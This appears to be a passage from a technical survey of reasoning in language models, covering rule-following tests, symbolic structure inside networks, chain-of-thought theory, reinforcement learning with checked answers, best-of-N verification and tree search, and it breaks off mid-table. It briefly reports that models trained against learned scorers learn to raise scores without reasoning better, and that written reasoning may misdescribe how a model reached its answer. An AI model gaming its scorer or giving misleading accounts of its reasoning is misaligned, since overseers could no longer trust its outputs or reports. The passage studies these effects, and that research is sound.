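In chess, the network had to apply known rules to new arrangements. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki tested the same ability in logic in their 2026 conference paper, *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*. They separated two skills that researchers often treat as one. The first is learning short arguments and extending them to longer ones. The second is learning long arguments and recognizing the shorter ones inside them. For example, a model that has learned that "all a are b, all b are c and all c are d" implies "all a are d" should also recognize that "all a are b and all b are c" implies "all a are c".

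Researchers trained two models, Google's small FLAN-T5-base and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o-mini, to pick out from a list of about 40 statements exactly those needed to prove a given conclusion. The statements used made-up words, such as "All preac are verde", so that knowledge of the world could not help. The training data contained hundreds of thousands of examples but left out either the longest or the shortest chains of reasoning.

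Long chains were difficult whether or not the models had trained on chains of that length. GPT-4o-mini was right on 83% of them when its training included such lengths and 82% when it did not, and the corresponding figures for FLAN-T5-base were 79% and 80%. Leaving short chains out of training did more damage. Accuracy on short chains fell from 98% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini and from 99% to 84% for FLAN-T5-base. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one form of argument fell from 91% to 20%. An example of that form is that all poodles are dogs, all lions are cats and some poodles are not cats, so some dogs are not lions.

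Part of the drop comes from strict scoring. GPT-4o-mini often added statements that the proof did not need, and accepting those answers raises its score from 76% to about 85%, but more than half of the gap remains. Both models are small and old by current standards, and current models almost always solved the logical deduction problems in the Google exam described earlier. But we can't tell from that exam whether they have the same weakness, because testing for it requires control over what a model saw in training.

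Vargas Guzmán and colleagues also attached the trained models to a theorem prover. The prover needed about 500,000 steps to find a typical proof alone, but only about 250 when a model first suggested which statements to use. Even with the version of GPT-4o-mini trained without short chains, it needed only about 500. If the suggestion fails, the prover starts again with the full list, so the model's mistakes can slow the search but never produce a false proof. These counts exclude the language model's own computation.

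### Following a rule that contradicts training

A network that learned its rules from examples may also need to follow a rule it has just been given. In ordinary programming, for example, languages such as Python let programmers redefine what "+" does. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Each model received a short program in a simplified version of the C language, along with formal rules defining every instruction, and had to work out the final value of each variable.

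In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and x = 5 + 2 left x at 3. In another they replaced the symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely see. The logic was the same in both. They separately tested whether the models understood the notation, and most matched formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly.

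Swapped meanings caused far more errors than unfamiliar characters. On human-written programs, with the rules in one of two notations, o3-mini was right 100% of the time with the normal rules, 84% with unfamiliar characters and 41% with swapped meanings. GPT-5-mini scored 99%, 94% and 79%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained as a reasoning model, fell from 75% to 3% with swapped meanings, even when it wrote out its steps. The pattern suggests that the models often used the usual meaning of "+" despite the instructions, because if the rules had just been hard to apply, unfamiliar characters should have hurt accuracy at least as much.

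Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and scored 97% with swapped symbols, so a network can follow rules that conflict with its training, at least in short programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, Gemini was right 69% of the time with the normal rules and 26% with the swapped ones. When the models had to list every rule in the order it applied, the best score was 35%, on the short programs.

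Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models for short answers because long ones give more chances for mistakes. The models had to judge whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as a division by zero, and name the rule it broke. The open-source coding models they tested still relied on the symbols' usual meanings and did especially badly when the symbols changed, so long answers can't fully explain models' mistakes.

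The models in the first study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. For this job, though, an interpreter is already an exact alternative. Thimmaiah and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the programs in interpreters that follow the modified rules without reverting to the old meaning of "+".

### Symbols inside the network

These tests all measure a network's answers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks to see whether they develop something like symbols on their own.

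A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which each layer updates. It isn't obvious how such a list can record who did what to whom. If the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum doesn't show which animal is chasing the other.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who is also one of the paper's authors, published a solution in 1990 that gives each position a vector too. The word is the *filler* and its position is the *role*. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role gives a small grid, and adding up the grids gives one for the whole sentence. With these numbers, the first column of the grid is the subject and the second is the object. "Cats chase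 dogs" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "dogs chase cats" has them the other way round. In general the formula is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b are constants that stretch the grid into a vector of the right size.

McCoy and colleagues did not build this formula into the networks. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether ordinary networks have come to follow it:

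1. The researchers propose a set of fillers and roles, for example that each word in a sentence is a filler and its grammatical position is its role.
2. They choose values for f, r, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors over many inputs.
3. They take new inputs, replace the network's vectors with the formula's, and let the rest of the network produce its answer.
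4. They compare the result with other sets of roles, including one that gives every word the same role and so discards the order.

They first applied it to small networks that reverse a list of letters. The networks still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, but they performed very badly when all letters shared one role.

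The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning a sentence into the passive. In every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the part of the input that varied. When the roles suited the task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

They also edited the vectors to test whether the model uses this structure. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its position and added the one for 8, and the model answered −34 instead of −14. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model then transformed the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time. In most cases the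 formula also worked for word-position combinations that they had left out when fitting it. This suggests that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically rather than storing each pair separately.

These results undermine one argument for adding symbols by hand, that a network can't form structured representations without them. They don't show that the network reasons correctly with those representations. GPT-OSS solves only 76% of the syllogisms, and the formula roughly reproduces that accuracy. The formula describes how the model stores the input, but not how it draws a conclusion from it. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grows. The researchers also had to guess the roles in advance, for narrow tasks whose structure they already knew.

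The network's version of the structure is also imprecise. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model stores at its final period. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's cleaner copies, although it had trained only on the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are nearly, but not quite, symbol systems. They also suggest that networks may form such structure only for combinations they met in training, which would explain why they can still fail on new ones. This may be what happened with the short syllogisms.

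### Building exact rules into the network

If a network stores numbers and relations in a roughly symbolic form, programmers could try to attach exact rules to that form. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used a relative of Smolensky's scheme that keeps the combined vector the same length as its parts. It represents 842 as

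hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2,

where each term stands for a vector and ⊛ is an operation that binds two of them into one. A matching operation recovers a digit from the total, so a program can look up what is in the hundreds place.

Suppose the question is "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?", meaning the last three digits of the product. At layer 17 of the model's 32 layers, a small trained network translates the model's vector into a structured form that holds the two numbers and the type of problem. An ordinary Python function for that type computes 664. Another small network translates the answer back into a vector. The system averages this vector with the original one, and the remaining layers produce the reply. If the type of problem isn't similar enough to any the system has a function for, the model runs as usual.

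Dhanraj and Eliasmith compared their system with asking the model to reason step by step and with a standard method of further training. On average it solved 24.5 times as many problems, and its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability, was 82.86% lower. The 24.5-fold ratio is large partly because the alternatives did badly. If it holds for the whole set of problems, the alternatives solved at most about 4%.

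Dhanraj and Eliasmith's experiment shows that exact rules can work inside a language model, but only for a small set of problems. They trained the translation on eight types of calculation, each with its own hand-written function, using two numbers of at most three digits. The functions never make arithmetic mistakes, but the network that reads the numbers out of the model's vector can misread them. A model that calls an ordinary calculator gets the same exact arithmetic without any changes to its layers, and people can see which numbers it passed to the calculator.

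## Reasoning by writing out intermediate steps

The chess transformer chose each move in a single pass through its layers, and versions with more layers solved more puzzles, up to a point. A language model can also compute for longer without extra layers by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back as part of its input, and continuing from there.

### What a single pass can compute

A transformer does many calculations in parallel within each layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A longer input increases the number of calculations per layer but not the number of layers.

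Suppose an object can sit in any of 60 orientations, and a question lists n rotations to apply in order. In a single pass, a model can combine neighboring rotations in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ n rounds, or 3 for eight rotations and 10 for a thousand, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't handle lists beyond some length this way. A few layers can add up a long list of numbers because the order doesn't matter. The order of rotations does matter, and complexity theorists expect that no such shortcut exists for them.

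Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) state in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that its numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n and the depth, the longest path from input to output, does not grow. The rotation question is an example of a finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Under the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, transformers that answer at once can't simulate every such machine, regardless of training.

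### What written steps add

Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a chain of T tokens gives T passes in sequence. For the rotations, it is enough to write the orientation after each one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
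| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory that grows like log n |
| About n | Every finite-state machine, but nothing beyond what needs about n units of memory |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The general statement behind the table is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer solves by writing t(n) tokens, TIME is what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve in that many steps, and SPACE is what it can solve with that much memory. The left side holds because a transformer can write one token for each step of the machine. The right side holds because a machine with that much memory can store the written tokens and recompute everything else.

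The last row of the table matters most for the dispute over hybrids. For any program that runs in polynomial time, some transformer can solve the same problem by writing out steps, without a solver. So the claim that a solver is necessary can't be based on transformers being unable to express the procedure. Some puzzles may take more than polynomial time, but a solver would also take that long on them in the worst case.

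The left side of the formula depends on idealizations. Each attention head must give equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, no position may attend to itself, and the network must be able to rescale part of a vector separately, which makes it slightly more general than the usual design. The transformer in the proof also never makes a mistake. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. An ordinary processor runs the same steps with far less computation, which is a reason to use a solver even when one isn't necessary.

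### Expressing a procedure and learning it

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* by training small transformers on the rotation problem. Without written steps, networks with 2 layers followed about 8 rotations correctly, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. A 4-layer network that wrote down the orientation after each rotation was always right on lists of up to 128 rotations, the longest used. Replacing its written steps with filler reduced its accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

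Another experiment used a different set of 60 moves, for which a circuit of fixed depth exists. A network trained to answer immediately could in principle be right every time, but the trained networks were right only a quarter of the time on sequences of 128 moves. Networks trained to write down only every k-th orientation did no better than chance. With suitable training, a 4-layer network can follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so it could probably have handled the smaller gaps, but training failed to find the method.

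General language models can do badly even when the method is easy to state. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, the rotation problem in words. The prompt listed what each rotation does to every orientation, so n rotations needed only n look-ups. Using chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time on four rotations, 29% on eight, and at most 7.5% on longer lists.

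The largest models have become much better at answering without writing out intermediate steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to give its answer as the first token, with no chain of thought (CoT). Astra scored 100% on following a series of up to ten look-ups, each depending on the last, and on a set of causal reasoning questions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 63% and 44% respectively. But Astra solved only 31% of sudokus, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5, and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic conditions.

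The post estimates that Astra, without writing anything, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour. That range depends on adding ten imaginary sets of long tasks on which Astra scores zero. Without them, the estimate is 2.5 hours. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks that long, and would conclude only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes. A single pass still has a limit, but the theory doesn't specify it for a particular model, and the limit has changed a lot between two generations.

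### A search carried out in text

In the 24 Game, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each one once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Given 3, 5, 7 and 8, a chain of thought might run as follows:

1. "8 × 3 is already 24. That leaves 5 and 7, which would have to cancel out, but 7 − 5 is 2. No."
2. "Start again. 5 + 7 = 12, so I need 12 or 2 from 8 and 3. They make 11, 5 or 24. No."
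3. "Try 5 × 7 = 35. Now I need 11, and 8 + 3 = 11."
4. "Check: 35 − (8 + 3) = 24, and I used each number once."

The model proposes a branch, tests it, abandons it and goes back. It doesn't need a separate record of where to return, because the four numbers are still in its input. A search program would keep an explicit list of untried branches. It would test at most 3,888 combinations and either find a solution or show that none exists.

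The model tried only three branches because training had given it some sense of which ones look promising. But it checks a branch less thoroughly than a program would before abandoning it. In step 2 it considered only ways of combining 8 and 3 first, and never tried (12 − 8) × 3. That equals 12, so the model was right to abandon the branch, but it had not established that the branch would fail.

By contrast, the 2026 paper *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* calls chain of thought "fundamentally linear and non-backtracking" and argues that an early error inevitably spoils the result. This describes the earlier practice of prompting a model for a few steps that lead straight to an answer, but not reasoning models, whose steps can branch and backtrack even though their tokens are written in sequence.

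### Training with checked answers

Models learn to backtrack like this largely through reinforcement learning, and the best-documented case is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes the procedure. Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a model that had only learned to predict text, without human examples of how to reason. The training repeats these steps:

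1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, and writes a group of complete attempts.
2. The program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it runs the model's code on hidden tests.
3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score rᵢ with the others in the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
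4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. It limits how much one update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference version.

If one of four attempts is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

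When training scores only the final answer, an attempt that follows a wrong branch, notices the mistake and recovers receives the same reward as one that goes straight to the answer. If attempts that check and backtrack succeed more often, training makes both behaviors more common.

The training questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems, such as the 24 Game and logic-grid puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the model could practice only on problems that the available checkers could grade.

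R1 went through further stages of training, starting with a small set of reasoning examples that people and a language model had rewritten in a readable style. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by having the model answer questions repeatedly and keeping only the correct attempts. DeepSeek used learned scorers where helpfulness mattered and no program could check the answer.

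R1 can answer in plain text without tools, but exact checkers helped train it. The mathematics checker only compares two answers and has no method for finding either one. DeepSeek also tried an explicit tree search, without success.

### Keeping track over many steps

A chain of thought is useful only if its intermediate results are correct. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models a list of 8 to 16 items to rearrange into a target order by swapping neighbors. Any sequence of swaps that produced the target counted as correct, so a simple sorting routine would have been enough. The difficulty is mostly in keeping track of the current order after many swaps.

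Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 50% at 22 swaps for GPT-4o, 27 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and 31 for the smaller o3-mini. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those figures are lower bounds. The models mixed up the positions of items in 35% of failed attempts, applied a swap wrongly in 27%, stopped too early in 21% and went in circles in 11%. Asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

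Guo and colleagues fitted a formula in which errors become more likely as the chain gets longer. In step i, the chance of an error is ε₀ + ci, and the chance of getting through m steps without one is at most

exp(−mε₀ − cm(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 2% and c is 0.1 percentage points, which gives an accuracy of 78% after 10 steps, 50% after 22 and about 34% after 30. These match the measured accuracies because Guo and colleagues fitted ε₀ and c to them. Under the same formula, GPT-4o could maintain 95% accuracy for only two or three steps.

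They argue that the limit comes from the design of transformers, since training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions improved it by only 0.9 points, but one small model is weak evidence. Larger models of the same families reached 28 swaps, against 19 or 20 for the smaller ones, and the theorem on polynomial chains rules out any fixed limit on what a transformer can express. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run also suggests that the limit depends on doing everything in one chain, because Meyerson and colleagues started a fresh call for every move. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well last longer.

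An exact search program raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35% to 94% on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. The program helped every model at every length tested, which supports the claim that a symbolic component helps with this kind of bookkeeping.

### Branches that models repeat, drop and wrongly reject

An explicit search visits each branch once and abandons it only after finding that it fails. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely a chain of thought comes to this by turning chains into trees. The chains came from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, working on the 24 Game, logic grids and planning problems. Another language model labeled each step as, for example, deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch. An ordinary program then built the tree and worked out whether each branch could still lead to a solution.

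The model repeated itself a good deal, but most kinds of repetition took up about 1% of its tokens each. When it rechecked a result with nothing changed, it reversed its verdict less than 5% of the time. It used more tokens when it abandoned a branch that could still have succeeded, typically spending about a fifth of its total elsewhere. It returned to the branch in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task. It usually reached the answer some other way. When it had wrongly concluded that a branch was impossible, it returned much less often and spent a median of 37.5% of its tokens elsewhere.

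Invalid steps reduced accuracy the most. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of invalid steps, and most wrong answers depended on at least one. Between a sixth and a third of failed attempts contained a complete correct solution, but the model kept searching, and most of these attempts then ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. A search program with an exact checker would have stopped at the solution.

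These figures depend on how accurately Li and colleagues' method labels steps. Expert reviewers agreed with 78% of its labels for unsupported steps but only 32% of its labels for steps that left a good branch too early, so the estimated effect of abandoning branches is much less certain. Qwen3-8B is also far smaller than the leading models.

Smaller studies found related weaknesses. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that mistakes in chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's answers) often appeared early and then spread through steps that each looked coherent. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer by generating a new continuation from the same point, so an external search could help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested whether distilled models choose the right moment to backtrack.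 They backtracked too much on factual questions, where it lowered accuracy, and too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it helped. Whether the chain started with "Let" or "To" could affect its length, its structure and whether the answer was right.

### Whether the written steps do the work

For problems that need many dependent steps, He and colleagues prove that a language model must rely on the content of its chain of thought rather than do the real computation inside the network. If the chain is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy on long enough inputs falls to the best that a fixed-depth circuit can achieve, however the model was trained.

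They also tested mathematics problems, for which that limit is unknown. The researchers altered chains written by Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from R1, then made the models answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 competition-style problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain.

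In the sentence result, the model had already done the reasoning in order and at the end only needed to find the sentence that stated the answer, so the result isn't evidence that the order of reasoning is unimportant. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the AIME, the model got 33% right, and 38% of the shortened chains already contained the answer. When they kept three quarters, it got 60% right, and 68% of the chains contained the answer.

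Extra tokens can give some of the benefit of writing out steps even when they contain no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, though the model had no room to write steps. The extra tokens let the network do more calculations side by side within the same pass, so they help only with work that can be done in parallel. The filler made no difference on tasks where Astra was already near 100%.

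Models can also do extra sequential computation without writing text. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its vectors through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer the model favored after each repetition. In 32% of cases it settled on one option and then switched to another, and this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%. The limit from He and colleagues still applies if the number of repetitions is fixed, so the loop has to run longer on harder problems, as a chain of thought does.

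A model may need its written steps to reach an answer even if those steps poorly describe how it got there. The theorems of He and colleagues don't require the steps to be readable or accurate, and the small chess model trained on single best moves often wrote reasoning that didn't fit the move it played. DeepSeek-AI cautions that R1's vivid, first-person style mostly reflects its developers' choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

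## Adding an explicit search algorithm

Developers can use a separate program to control how many attempts a reasoning model makes, which attempts it continues and which one becomes the answer, instead of leaving the model to search within its own text.

### Many answers, one submission

The simplest such program asks the model the same question N times and submits one of the answers. Researchers call this *best-of-N sampling*. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

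1 − (1 − p)^N.

On a hard problem with p = 1%, that chance is 10% with 10 answers, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

The program then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. It can take a vote, which goes wrong whenever one particular mistake is more common than the right answer. Or it can use a *verifier*, meaning anything that accepts or rejects answers, such as a set of software tests, a second language model or a learned scorer. If the verifier accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

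pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose again that p = 1%, with a verifier that seems good: t = 100% and f = 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and all of them pass, but 495 of the 9,900 wrong answers also pass. So only 100 of the 595 accepted answers are right, about 17%.

Drawing more answers can't raise the result above this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of success when the program submits a random one of the accepted answers. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, the chance is

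(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With the same numbers as before, this gives:

| Answers drawn | At least one is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 500 | 99% | 17% |

The same verifier works well on an easy problem. If the model is right half the time, 95% of accepted answers are right. But the model needs search less on such problems, and the verifier accepts the most wrong answers on the problems where search would help most. For 90% of accepted answers to be right when p = 1%, the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. An exact checker with a correct specification accepts no wrong answers, so a low p only increases the number of attempts needed.

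### Mistakes that repeat

These formulas describe a single problem, but results over a set of problems depend on how much the problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar used published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every attempt at any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems can shrink far more slowly if the model has only a tiny chance of solving some of them.

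With enough samples, Llama produced at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%. Llama and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, which limits how much a second model would help.

Language models that act as judges also share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a 500-problem version of MATH were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. When judges share mistakes, adding more of them can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. Judges accept one in ten of the wrong answers 70% of the time because it is plausible, and never accept the rest. With one judge, 59% of accepted answers are right. A majority vote of very many judges accepts every right answer and every plausible wrong one, so the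 share falls to 53%. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower this share when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on the MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of choosing among those that pass a check. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models this with separate score distributions for right and wrong answers. As N, the number of sampled answers, grows, only the highest scores matter. If a few wrong answers outscore the best right ones, sampling more answers eventually produces one of them, and the success rate falls.

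Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that had taken the model two attempts, 35% of those that had taken three or four, and 49% of those that had taken five to eight. Language models that rechecked the same kind of solutions rejected at most about half as many. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical argument, that on hard prompts the chance of accepting a bad answer rises with N, the number of answers sampled.

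### Tree search on a board

Best-of-N sampling finishes every attempt, even one that went wrong in its first line. A tree search evaluates unfinished attempts and spends more effort on the promising ones. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), runs a large number of simulations before each move. In the board game Go, each simulation has four stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in its tree until it reaches a position whose moves it has not yet added.
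2. *Expansion.* Code lists the legal moves there and adds them to the tree. The neural network gives each one a prior, a first guess at how likely it is to be the best move.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the chance of winning from the new position. If the game is over, the rules give the result.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of each move and updates its average value.

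During selection, the program uses a rule called PUCT. At each position it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and c is 1:

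| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The program tries B because it has examined B less, although A has the better average. If the simulation ends in a position worth only 0.1, B's average drops to 0.48 and its total to 0.618, and the next simulation goes to A. For any move that gets most of the visits, n(a) grows faster than √N, so the averages gradually outweigh the priors. AlphaZero runs 1,600 simulations and then normally plays the move with the most visits.

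The study notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program, explain why a search this small is enough. A Go game can last about 300 moves with up to 361 choices each, so nobody can search the full tree. The priors narrow the search because the program rarely visits moves that look bad, and the value estimates make it shallower because the program doesn't have to play each line to its end.

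Alsakka (2026) added Monte Carlo tree search to a small chess network of 3.45 million parameters without retraining it. The network's rating rose by 286 Elo points with 800 simulations per move, and by about 55 more each time the number of simulations doubled, with no sign of leveling off at 12,800.

### The same search on text

To apply MCTS to a language model, a program treats the question and the text so far as the position, and a piece of new text as a move. The size of a move must be chosen first. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) compares using tokens and using sentences as moves. If each move is one token, the program can list every possible move, but a 300-token answer makes a tree 300 levels deep. If each move is a sentence or a line of working, the same answer may take only ten levels, but there are far too many possible lines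 to list, so the program considers only a handful of candidates written by the model. If each move is a whole attempt, the tree has one level and the method becomes best-of-N sampling.

In the earlier 24 Game example with 3, 5, 7 and 8, each move can be a line of working. The model might propose "8 × 3 = 24, leaving 5, 7 and 24", "7 − 5 = 2, leaving 2, 3 and 8", and "5 × 7 = 35, leaving 3, 8 and 35". Only the last can still reach 24. A learned scorer, called a *value network*, rates all three. The program passes the ratings back up the search tree, selects a line with a rule such as PUCT, and has the model propose continuations. If the scorer mistakenly rates the first two lines higher, the program wastes most of its simulations on them.

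Jang's interview notes give two reasons why search over thoughts works less well than search in Go. The number of possible next thoughts has no limit, and it is much harder to predict whether half a solution will succeed than whether a Go position is winning. According to a comment on the forum post *Planning in LLMs Insights from AlphaGo*, AlphaZero's search gives it new, reliable information because it plans over a perfect simulator of its game, while a search over text that relies on another language model's judgment may only learn to exploit that model's mistakes. This applies less to the 24 Game, where arithmetic can check a finished answer, than to questions whose answers can't be checked by rule.

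### Training a scorer for unfinished answers

In 2023 OpenAI researchers published about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions and trained a scorer on them. Other researchers have replaced the human judgments with repeated sampling. They stop a solution after a step, have the model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after one step but only one of eight succeeds after the next, the later step was probably a mistake.

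The method that needs the least computation uses only finished solutions. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama2-7B on worked examples and saved three versions of it. Each version wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers kept 17 distinct solutions per problem from each version. They labeled a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The value network, which uses the language model's layers plus a small output part, then learned to predict this label from each unfinished solution. If a solution has five sound steps and an error in the sixth, all six steps are labeled 0. The network can learn that the early steps were sound only if other solutions share them and reach the right answer.

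DeepSeek tried step scorers while developing R1 and gave them up. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives several reasons. In general reasoning, it's hard to define a single step and to tell whether it's right, since automatic labels can be poor and human labels don't scale. A model trained against a learned scorer also learns to get high scores without reasoning better, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. In long chains of thought, the model may later contradict or revise what it wrote earlier. A wrong step that it is about to correct does no harm, but a scorer that reads only the text so far can't take the later correction into account.

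DeepSeek still considered step scorers good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but objected that they added little in large-scale training relative to the computing they required.

### When a bigger search does worse

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested how well their value network guided an AlphaZero-style search when it got more computing. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the 24 Game. On both, accuracy fell at the largest budget. They then changed how the search divides its simulations, which stopped the decline:

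| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, tokens per problem | 500–2,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 16,000–18,000 |
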